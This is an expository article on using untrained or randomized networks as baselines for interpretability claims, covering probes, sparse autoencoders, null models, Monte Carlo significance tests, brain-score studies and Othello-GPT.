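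Conditional probing alone doesn't show that a layer learned the information it adds. If B is the embedding of a single word, any information about neighbouring words counts as added by the layer, even if random weights mixed it in. In the invented example, the random network has a conditional gain of up to five points. To find out what training contributed, a researcher can run the same analysis on a random network or use that network's activations as B.

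### Labels that the word can't give away

A well-chosen test set can hold the per-word baseline to chance. Many English words, such as "love" and "walk", can be nouns or verbs. If each word appears equally often as a noun and as a verb, no rule based on the word alone can exceed 50% accuracy. The same limit applies to a probe on the word's embedding, because the vector is the same in both uses. A higher score requires context, but random layers also supply some context, so the score need not come from learning.

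A simple check is to give the model single words without their sentences. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) did this for a task in which a probe must find information about one word in the vectors of the other words in the sentence. The probe performed at chance when the model processed those other words in isolation, so success on the full task requires context.

Researchers can also train the probe on some word types and test it on others. A probe on a random embedding table should then fail, but one on trained embeddings may still succeed, because those embeddings group similar words together. A baseline that sees characters may also succeed, because it can use endings such as "-ing".

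Word statistics are often enough to identify the right answer even after the most obvious words are removed from a test. Barenholtz used short stories about characters who feel one of twelve emotions, written under instructions not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Averaged static word vectors still identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most frequent emotion. Stories about grief share many other words even when they don't use the word "grief".

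Testing a classifier on a different kind of text from its training data is stricter. Garg found that an n-gram classifier could tell true from false statements comparing two numbers with 97% to 99% accuracy. When it was trained on these comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%. Published probes on language models got 97% on the same transfer, so they weren't relying on wording that the two datasets had in common.

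Another option is to test probes on inputs with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes can tell what kind of capability a request calls for, using 220 requests whose surface cues point to the wrong answer. Probes on a Llama model beat a bag-of-words classifier by 12 to 23 points, depending on the property, but such a test rules out only the cues its designers thought of.

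Barenholtz trained probes on all continents but one and tested them on the remaining one. Every representation, including Llama's, did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. The high R² values in the table above therefore depend on training the probes on other places from the same region.

### Sparse autoencoders that set the token aside

Latents for single tokens, which make random transformers look interpretable, are also common in autoencoders for trained models. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They argue that short, common sequences appear far more often in the training text than any particular longer context, so reconstructing them is the easiest way to reduce the reconstruction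 error.

Dooms and Wilhelm therefore add a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D + L(t),

where L(t) is the table's vector for the current token t. It starts out as the activation that the model produces when the token appears with no context, and training then adjusts it. The latents h only have to account for the rest.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents. Replacing the layer 12 activations of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with an ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the tokenized version. In a small blind rating on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity of TopK latents rose from 1.7 to 3.0.

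Some of the improvement in reconstruction may come from the table's size. For GPT-2 small, the table holds about 50,000 vectors of 768 numbers, twice as many numbers as the encoder and decoder combined. The encoder still receives the full activation, so latents can respond to single tokens, though this helps reconstruction less than it would without the table. The table doesn't cover pairs of tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm leave to future work.

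The method should be especially useful for comparing trained and random transformers. In a random transformer, the table should capture much of what makes the latents easy to describe, and good descriptions of the remaining latents would be harder to dismiss.

The problem persists in more recent work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and text. Temporal autoencoders, a newer design, encourage latents to stay similar from one token to the next. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that these autoencoders still learn to reproduce the state at each token, and proposes working with longer chunks of text. These designs encourage broader latents, but they don't subtract the token's contribution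 as a lookup table does.

### Following a score from step 0

If a model's developers have released its training checkpoints, a researcher can run the same probe on each one and see when the score starts to differ from its value at initialization. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa needed more than half of its training to reach 97% of its best score on most tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, much longer than it needed for grammar. On one reasoning test, which asked the model to choose between words such as "always" and "never" in sentences like "A chicken … has horns", it scored highest at initialization. A researcher who tested only the final model could have wrongly attributed its score on that test to training, when training had lowered it.

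The choice of probe affects the curve. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer scored much higher than linear ones even on the untrained model, sometimes coming close to the highest score of all. A curve that starts near the top can't show much learning, so they used linear probes.

A rising curve also doesn't show where in the network the improvement happened, since better embeddings alone could raise the score at every layer. Tracking the embedding layer's score alongside those of the higher layers helps locate the improvement. If the scores rise together, the higher layers may just be passing on what the embeddings have learned, but if the higher layers improve more than the embedding layer on a test that requires context, they are adding something themselves.

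### Input structure that the model uses

A model may still use the information when the increment over the input is small. It is reasonable for a model to represent the structure of its input, and later layers may depend on that structure.

In Zhong and Andreas's modular addition models, for example, the random layers relied on the circular arrangement of the trained embeddings. A probe for a number's position on the circle would do no better on the layers' outputs than on the embeddings, which already encode that position. But random layers failed at the task when the embeddings were random too.

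Something similar may be true of places and dates in language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the map-like and circular arrangements of their representations to how often words occur together. It proves this for word-embedding models and finds that the theory's predictions also hold for larger models. It also argues that these arrangements matter because models use them to make predictions. A structure can therefore come from simple word statistics and still be useful to the model.

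Barenholtz likewise doesn't conclude that language models lack a model of the world, and treats experiments that change a model's activations as a separate kind of evidence. Only such experiments can show that a model uses a piece of information, whether the increment is small or large.

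## Which random baselines to run and how to test against them

"Random baseline" can mean several different controls. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that randomizing part of an autoencoder and randomizing the language model it reads test different explanations of a good result. The best null model usually lacks whatever the claim is about but otherwise stays as close as possible to the trained network.

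### Eight null models

A block in this table is one attention layer together with its MLP.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original initialization | Architecture, tokenizer, input text | Everything training added, including to the embeddings | Did training contribute to the score? |
| Re-randomized weights | Also the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The arrangement of the weights | Does the score need learned weights, or only weights of that size? |
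| Random blocks, trained embeddings | What the embeddings learned | What the blocks learned | Do the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings? |
| One re-randomized block | All the other blocks | What that block learned | Does the result depend on that block? |
| Weights permuted within each matrix | Every weight value, including rare large ones | The position of each value | Could a few very large weights explain the score? |
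| Random rotation of activations | Distances and angles between activations | The role of individual units | Are single units special? |
| Noise inputs | The trained blocks | Word identity and everything else about the text | Does the method find structure when the input has none? |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link between activations and labels | How well does the probe score with nothing to predict? |

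Running several of these baselines together can help separate the sources of a probe's score. In an invented example, a probe scores 70% on the original initialization, 80% on random blocks with trained embeddings, and 85% on the trained model. Training then accounts for 15 points, ten of which require only trained embeddings. Some of the other five may come from trained blocks merely preserving information that random blocks lose.

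None of the eight baselines suits a claim about what fine-tuning changed, because a random network differs from a fine-tuned one in much more than the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues instead repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds. They compared the models' graphs of linked latents on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. Testing only one fine-tuned model would not have shown how much of the distance from the original can vary from run to run.

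### Controls that can mislead

Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more than the step-0 models did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. They suspect this is because initial and trained weights differ in size. Matching the mean and variance of the weights helps, but a trained matrix may still stretch a few directions much more than a random one does, so it is worth comparing the typical length of the activations at each layer before comparing scores.

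"Permuted weights" can mean that a layer's hidden units were reordered along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged, or that the values within a matrix were scrambled, which destroys it. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) also draws this distinction. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) uses reordering in a study where Claude describes small networks from their weights. The outputs changed by less than 0.00001 on 4,096 random inputs, so an accurate description shouldn't change either.

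Scrambling a network's weights can destroy too much to be informative. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model described an image classifier from its weights. When the weights were scrambled, the language model was less confident but still claimed to see natural images, which is little evidence of how it reads an intact network. Renumbering the output classes was a more informative test because it left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. The language model still used the dataset's usual class order and, in a single run, was wrong about all nine class pairs it interpreted.

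Rotating the activations does nothing to an unrestricted linear probe. If R is the rotation and w holds the probe's weights, then

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x,

so a probe with weights Rw makes exactly the same predictions as before. A penalty on the length of w doesn't change this, since w and Rw are equally long. A sparse autoencoder trained afresh on the rotated activations should also do about as well as before. Rotation is informative only for methods that give single coordinates a special role, such as a probe on a few chosen neurons, or for a dictionary trained before the rotation.

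Shuffled labels are a weak control for a different reason. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across sequences ten times for models from three seeds. On a parity task, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. This is a good check for set-up mistakes, but a probe on an untrained network could pass it too. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) argues that a control that scores at chance by construction can't fail, so researchers shouldn't offer it as evidence on its own. That study probes video models for whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its more useful baseline uses only brightness, contrast and motion, and scores between 0.58 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. The weakest model result was 0.16 above its baseline.

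### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first published in December 2025 and later revised, turns the comparison into a hypothesis test. The researcher creates B random networks, runs the complete analysis on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe on the trained network scores 82%, and probes on three of 100 random networks score at least 82%. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and if even one of them scores at least 82%, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

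The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the draws. If it were no different from the random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1 gives an invalid test. With 20 random networks, the p-value without the 1 is at most 0.05 whenever at most one of them does as well as the trained network. That happens by chance with probability 2/21, so a test meant to give 5% false positives would give almost 10%.

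Adding random networks can make the test less likely to detect a real difference, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains for permutation tests. At a threshold of 0.05, with 19 to 38 random networks, the trained network must beat every one, which gets harder as more are added. With 39, one random network can match or beat it. If each random network has a 2% chance of doing so, the test detects the difference 68% of the time with 19 random networks, 46% with 38 and 82% with 39. So 19, 39 or 99 random networks is slightly better than 20, 40 or 100.

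Each random network has to go through every step, including tuning the probe and choosing the best layer. Otherwise the trained network gets more chances to do well. Testing 12 layers separately also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12 at each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. An alternative that needs fewer random networks is to take each network's best score over all its layers and run one test on those scores.

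Even when the null includes full re-initialization, a random network will still pass at the 0.05 level up to one time in twenty, so *The Dead Salmons* slightly overstates the case when it says that no dead salmons can remain. A low p-value also shows only that the trained network isn't a typical draw from the chosen null, and it may differ only in having larger weights.

### A small p-value and a small effect

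Wide random networks often get nearly identical scores, so the test can detect a tiny difference. If 100 random networks all score between 74.8% and 75.2% and the trained one scores 75.5%, p is about 0.01, but the trained network scores only about half a point higher than a typical random one.

*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compares seven pretrained models with five random initializations of each on time series classification. The average gain from pretraining was 2.58 percentage points. A test that pooled all 183 combinations of model and dataset gave p < 0.001, although the random networks did better in 53 of them.

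The pooled test also uses the same datasets up to seven times, so its evidence is less independent than it looks. When Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested each model separately and corrected for the number of tests, only NuTime had a significant gain (5.19 points). They warn that the other six results don't show that pretraining has no effect.

Their data also show why it matters which kind of variation a test uses. For one model, the gain was 1.43 points, while the random networks' average score varied by only about 0.3 points between seeds, so the gain on these datasets probably isn't due to a lucky draw of random weights. But the 95% confidence interval across datasets ran from −2.02 to 4.67 points, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

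With few runs, even a large effect may not be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved their graph by 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs. But they had only four runs for that comparison, and they prove that k runs can't give a p-value guaranteed to be below 1/(k + 1), or 0.2 here, however large the effect.

A useful report therefore gives how far the score exceeds the null in ordinary units, the spread of the null scores, the number of random networks, the p-value, and an interval that reflects variation in the test data.

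### Proposed standards

Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines and measures of abstractness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues set out a protocol for new types of autoencoder. Researchers train the new autoencoder and its three partly random versions with the same data and settings, then score all four on every measure used to support the claim. They use several seeds where possible and interpret the gap on each measure separately, without giving an overall pass or fail.

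*The Dead Salmons* proposes broader rules for any method. Researchers should specify the behaviour they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They should then report how well the best explanation fits, how much it varies, which null models it beats and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. These rules are harder to turn into a checklist, but they cover the case where a circuit beats every random baseline and many other circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

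### A short list by method

| Method | Controls to run first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The same probe on an untrained network and on the trained embeddings; random labels fixed for each word | One pass over the data per random network, plus refitting the probe |
| Saliency map | Maps from several fully randomized networks, compared with the trained map and with the input | At least one forward and one backward pass per image and network |
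| Sparse autoencoder | The same autoencoder trained on a re-randomized model; a frozen-encoder version on the trained model; the share of single-token latents | Training each extra autoencoder and paying for the judge |
| Circuit | Random circuits with the same number of components in each layer; the same search on an untrained network | One evaluation per random circuit; one full search per network |
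| Alignment map | The same map fitted to an untrained network; a test on new names or other new content | Training the map again for each network |

Shuffled labels and rotations need the least compute because they reuse stored activations. The other six null models need at least part of a new pass through the network. *The Dead Salmons* argues that such controls needn't take much compute, which is true for probes.

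Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for each sparse autoencoder. Their protocol takes about 48 hours with one seed and 144 with three. A Monte Carlo test with 19 random autoencoders would take 228 hours for a single layer and a single kind of baseline. Most groups will have to run only a few random autoencoders and pay more attention to the size of the difference than to a p-value.

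Drawing random circuits takes little compute, so it is practical to test against many of them, and sometimes this is necessary. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of attention heads that supposedly handle visual information in a vision-language model with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. On a measure of how well the heads could steer the model, individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. None of the discovered sets did significantly better than its 20 random counterparts. For two settings, the study increased the number of random sets to 250, which lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.048 to 0.004.

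One draw of a random baseline is sometimes enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled random sets of attention heads and repeated this with eight more seeds. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, and the original draw was typical. In Pythia 1B, differences between seeds dominated the result. A few extra draws will usually show whether one is enough.

### Objections

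*The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. Passing doesn't show that an explanation is correct, but failing is informative, and some popular scores do fail. Researchers can choose harder null models, such as a partly trained checkpoint. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns that a procedure may reject the null models its designers chose and still accept others. It also found that its tests sometimes lacked sensitivity. This is a reason to include a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, because without one a negative result may only mean that the method can't detect much.

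A more serious objection is that random networks differ from all trained networks in many ways, including the size of the weights and the directions a layer amplifies, and any of these differences could make a trained network stand out. Re-randomization controls for only some of them, so a network trained on something else is often a better comparison. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses small language models to predict recorded brain responses to language, and compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on computer code. The study also includes random models, but only to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

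*The Dead Salmons* argues that exploratory work needs no test, because its purpose is to find hypotheses. That seems right as long as the researcher presents the result as a hypothesis and later tests it on new data. Even then, trying the method on one random network takes little effort and can prevent months of work on a pattern that was there before training.

Others care mainly about whether an explanation is useful for some task. *The Dead Salmons* argues that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead without a null model or an estimate of uncertainty. In the time-series study, for example, ROCKET, a method based on random convolutional filters, averaged 75.4% on the datasets that all the methods shared, while the best pretrained model averaged 73.1%. (The pretrained models' scores are averages over four classifiers, so the comparison isn't exact.) Without ROCKET's score for comparison,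 the pretrained model would look useful. But someone who only wants a working detector of toxic text has little reason to care whether it relies on learned computation or on vocabulary, provided it keeps working on new text.

### How often papers include random baselines

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026 report a random baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists missing baselines, such as random activations, among the field's current weaknesses, but gives no figure. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says the field still has no standard system for auditing experiments.

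The closest thing to a count of papers that run random baselines is an audit of ten papers by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. None of the ten contained what they call a falsifiability test. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis, and seven had neither. However, the papers are mostly from 2023 and 2024, Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, and only one person coded them. Having neither is also a poor proxy for lacking a random baseline, since one of the seven, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues, compared a trained transformer with a random one.

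Larger surveys have not measured how often studies use random baselines. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify explainability papers from five major conferences in 2025, including 108 from ACL and 79 from CVPR. It recorded whether papers claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations and whether they compared their method with existing ones, but a paper can do both without analysing a random network. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss random baselines in their survey but don't count the studies that use them.

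## Earlier interpretability claims compared with untrained baselines

Results from random networks make sparse autoencoder scores and flexible alignment maps weaker evidence of learning. The effect on claims based on simple readouts, such as linear probes, is more mixed. Comparison with an untrained baseline leaves some of these claims unsupported, weakens others and strengthens a few.

### Sentiment, grammar and places

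*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied its Monte Carlo test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the first, a linear probe classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of fully random copies of BERT. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment.

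BERT may still have learned about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and the test may have been too small to detect what it had learned. Each probe trained on 900 sentences, with 768 numbers representing each sentence. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of so few points in that many dimensions, so without strong regularization the probe could have memorized the training labels using either network's representations.

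The second task was tagging parts of speech in 500 sentences. The trained model did much better than always choosing the most common tag. Its advantage over random copies was much smaller, and only the middle layers were significantly better. The random copies also had random embeddings, so the trained model's better word vectors could explain some of the difference. With only 100 random networks, no layer's result could remain significant after the simplest correction for testing 12 layers.

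For the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, averaged over the tokens of each place name. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, with only their blocks randomized. The random blocks lowered R² from about 0.45 to 0.38, and by the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

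The gap could still be small. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.003, for example, the gap would be only 0.075, about as much as a trained layer could gain just by preserving the information in the embeddings.

### Maps of the world in larger models

The place names come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which made a stronger claim about larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 39,585 places around the world and got R² values of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91, respectively. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have some basic ingredients of a world model.

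A test on a 160-million-parameter model can't overturn these results. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia models, including that one, and found them strikingly worse than Llama. They suspect this is because Llama trained on about seven times as much text. They also read only the last token of each name. For "Los Angeles", a probe at the embedding layer would get "Angeles" but not "Los", while an average over the name would include both. Some of the improvement they found in the first half of the layers may therefore come from attention combining the tokens of a name.

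The small test shows that a probe can get a respectable R² without any learned layers, but Barenholtz's comparison on Llama-2-7B is a better guide to how much to weaken the original claim. In that comparison, the best layer accounted for 70% to 75% of the variance that the averaged embeddings left unexplained, a substantial contribution.

As Barenholtz's results suggest, a probe could also do this well if the model represented only countries and not coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem, so they trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the smallest Llama model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the place's country was left out of training.

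The same check gave different results on other data. For places in New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.33 to 0.47, which is close to guessing. For historical figures' years of death, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.129 to 0.133. The evidence that probes extend to unseen periods is therefore better than the evidence that they extend to unseen regions.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same datasets to fit more flexible functions of time and location to Llama-2-7B, and tests them on held-out names to guard against memorization. Fitting these functions to a model with random blocks and trained embeddings would still be useful, because more flexible functions can extract more from the embeddings.

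### Why untrained models predict brain recordings

A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text. Researchers fit a linear regression, in effect a probe with brain responses as labels, to predict the response at each voxel or electrode from the activations. They then test it on held-out recordings.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared how well 43 models matched brain activity in three datasets. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored best, but untrained transformers also did surprisingly well, and the researchers concluded that architecture contributes substantially to the match. EPFL's *New preprint* (2024), which announces a follow-up study, attributes the untrained models' scores to the way models split text into tokens and combine them. The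 EPFL group built a small untrained network on this principle and reported state-of-the-art scores.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, proposed a less interesting explanation, starting with how the earlier study had split its data. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in an fMRI scanner. Brain signals at neighbouring moments are similar whatever the person is reading, and a random split puts sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar vectors. A baseline that did only this, with no access to the text, beat trained GPT2-XL.

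When the researchers kept whole passages together, that baseline scored zero by design. Untrained GPT2-XL still predicted some of the brain activity, but the sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted it better.

A random transformer encodes length because of GELU, the nonlinear step in its MLP layers. If the inputs to GELU follow a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. The next random matrix turns this shared average into a fixed vector b, which the layer adds at every token. Summed over the n tokens of a sentence, the activations are

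n × b + (parts that differ between tokens),

so a linear regression can recover n. Position is available because each place in the text has its own random vector, which is the same in every passage.

Feghhi and colleagues found that adding features from untrained GPT2-XL to length and position made predictions worse on average. Prediction did not improve significantly for any voxel after correction for multiple comparisons. In one of the two experiments, the best layer for six of ten random seeds was the embedding layer, which comes before any attention is applied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the transformer's computations are brain-like before training.

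*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to all three original datasets. In each, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained. The study EPFL announced had also used random splits.

Evidence from other recordings doesn't favour the transformer architecture either. Using fMRI recordings of people listening to an audiobook, *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that random word vectors predicted activity in some brain regions significantly better than untrained transformers did. The paper suggests that a fixed vector for each word helps with common words, and that mixing in context makes those vectors less consistent. Fixed vectors also help part-of-speech probes on random embeddings. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural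 language processing* found that random transformers predict brain responses reliably, but with an average correlation of only 0.02.

The claim that transformers resemble the brain before training therefore has little support, and the claim that they do after training is weaker than it first seemed. Hadidi and colleagues found that position, word rate and, for one dataset, static word vectors account for more than 80% of what trained GPT2-XL explains about brain responses. They caution that position can be entangled with content, since passages often present information in a similar order. A brain response that position predicts may therefore still be a response to language.

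*Language, Not Code Abstraction* measured what training adds by comparing 25 small GPT-2 models, trained on children's stories or on four kinds of computer code, with three that had random weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over all layers.

| Recordings | Random | Trained on code | Trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 243 sentences (fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
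| Tuckute, 1,000 sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank, spoken stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko, word by word (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The models trained on code had positive scores, but about the same as those of the random models. Training on stories clearly helped on two of the four sets, though on one of them, the Tuckute sentences, the random models still reached 84% of the story-trained models' score. The advantage of stories over code was statistically significant on both sets. The advantage over random weights was about as large but not significant after correction, because the study had only three random models.

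Researchers can also randomize the brain data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained Pythia models to match the geometry of fMRI responses, which raised a similarity score from 0.095 to 0.337. Training on responses shuffled between sentences, or on pure noise, raised it to 0.31. Nearly all of the increase came from the extra training objective, not from anything specific to the brain.

### Board states in Othello

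The random baseline supports the original claim about Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, it predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates after the seventh layer.

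| Network (error, %) | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 22.2 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%, so the untrained network's activations help considerably. Li and colleagues expected this because a random network preserves some information about which moves the players made. Working out a disc's colour also requires following all the flips, which a more powerful probe could do only from the trained network's activations.

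Here, adding a hidden layer to the probe widened the gap between trained and untrained networks from 6.5 points to 24.5. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite for grammar, where a hidden layer narrowed the gap. If the hidden layer were computing most of the answer itself, it should have helped with both networks.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probe doesn't need a hidden layer if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. They report only 34% to 37% for a random network, which is suspiciously low, since always answering "empty" should give about 53%. The claim still holds against Garg's baseline that ignores flips, which is a fairer comparison, but the margin is smaller because that baseline reaches 81%.

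The network also uses this information to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner in the activations by adding a vector from the probe, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.1 with it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that the information is concentrated in very few directions. After the two directions that a probe used for a square were removed, a newly trained linear probe performed no better than chance.

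However, the board state doesn't explain everything the network does. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. The network may use simpler rules when few squares are empty.

### Concepts in single dimensions

*The Signs Were Always There* looks for concepts in individual coordinates of the residual stream, using only whether each number is positive or negative. The study chose 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, with 50 example tokens for each. It scores a coordinate by

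(1 + |p − q|) / 2,

where p is the share of the concept's tokens for which the coordinate is positive, and q is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. A concept counts as detectable if at least one coordinate scores 0.75 or more.

In trained models, nearly every concept passed. The table compares average scores before and after training.

| Model | Untrained score | Trained score | Detectable concepts, untrained |
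|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.84 | 11 of 175 |

The zeros are expected by chance. In a random model, "lion" and "tiger" have unrelated vectors, so the sign of each coordinate is close to a coin toss for every token. If a coordinate is positive for half the vocabulary, it can reach 0.75 only if all 50 tokens have the same sign, and the probability of that is about 1 in 560 trillion. The best of 2,560 coordinates should score about 0.63 by chance.

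Mistral's 11 concepts are harder to explain. The study attributes Mistral's higher scores to its smaller vocabulary strengthening similarities between embeddings. But related words shouldn't have similar embeddings when the embeddings are random. Another possibility is that the smaller vocabulary left some concepts with fewer usable tokens. If a concept had only ten tokens, about eight of Mistral's 4,096 coordinates would give them all the same sign by chance. The study used one random seed per model, so it can't show how much the number of concepts varies between seeds.

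The result supports the claim that these concepts come from training, but not the claim that the layers compute them, because the random models also had random embeddings, and in two of the trained models the embedding matrix alone was enough to detect all 175 concepts.

### What the surviving claims have in common

Which claims survive depends on the property being tested, not the type of tool, since probes gave no evidence of learning for sentiment but strong evidence for Othello. A probe can often predict a review's sentiment from the words it contains, and a sentence's length from a sum over its tokens, and random layers preserve that information. But random layers have no way to track flipped discs in Othello or to give related words similar vectors.

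Experiments that change the activations also support the Othello and single-dimension claims. Flipping the signs of a concept's coordinates in a trained model made the model less likely to produce that concept's words, while flipping random coordinates did not. The probe results for sentiment and parts of speech include no such test.
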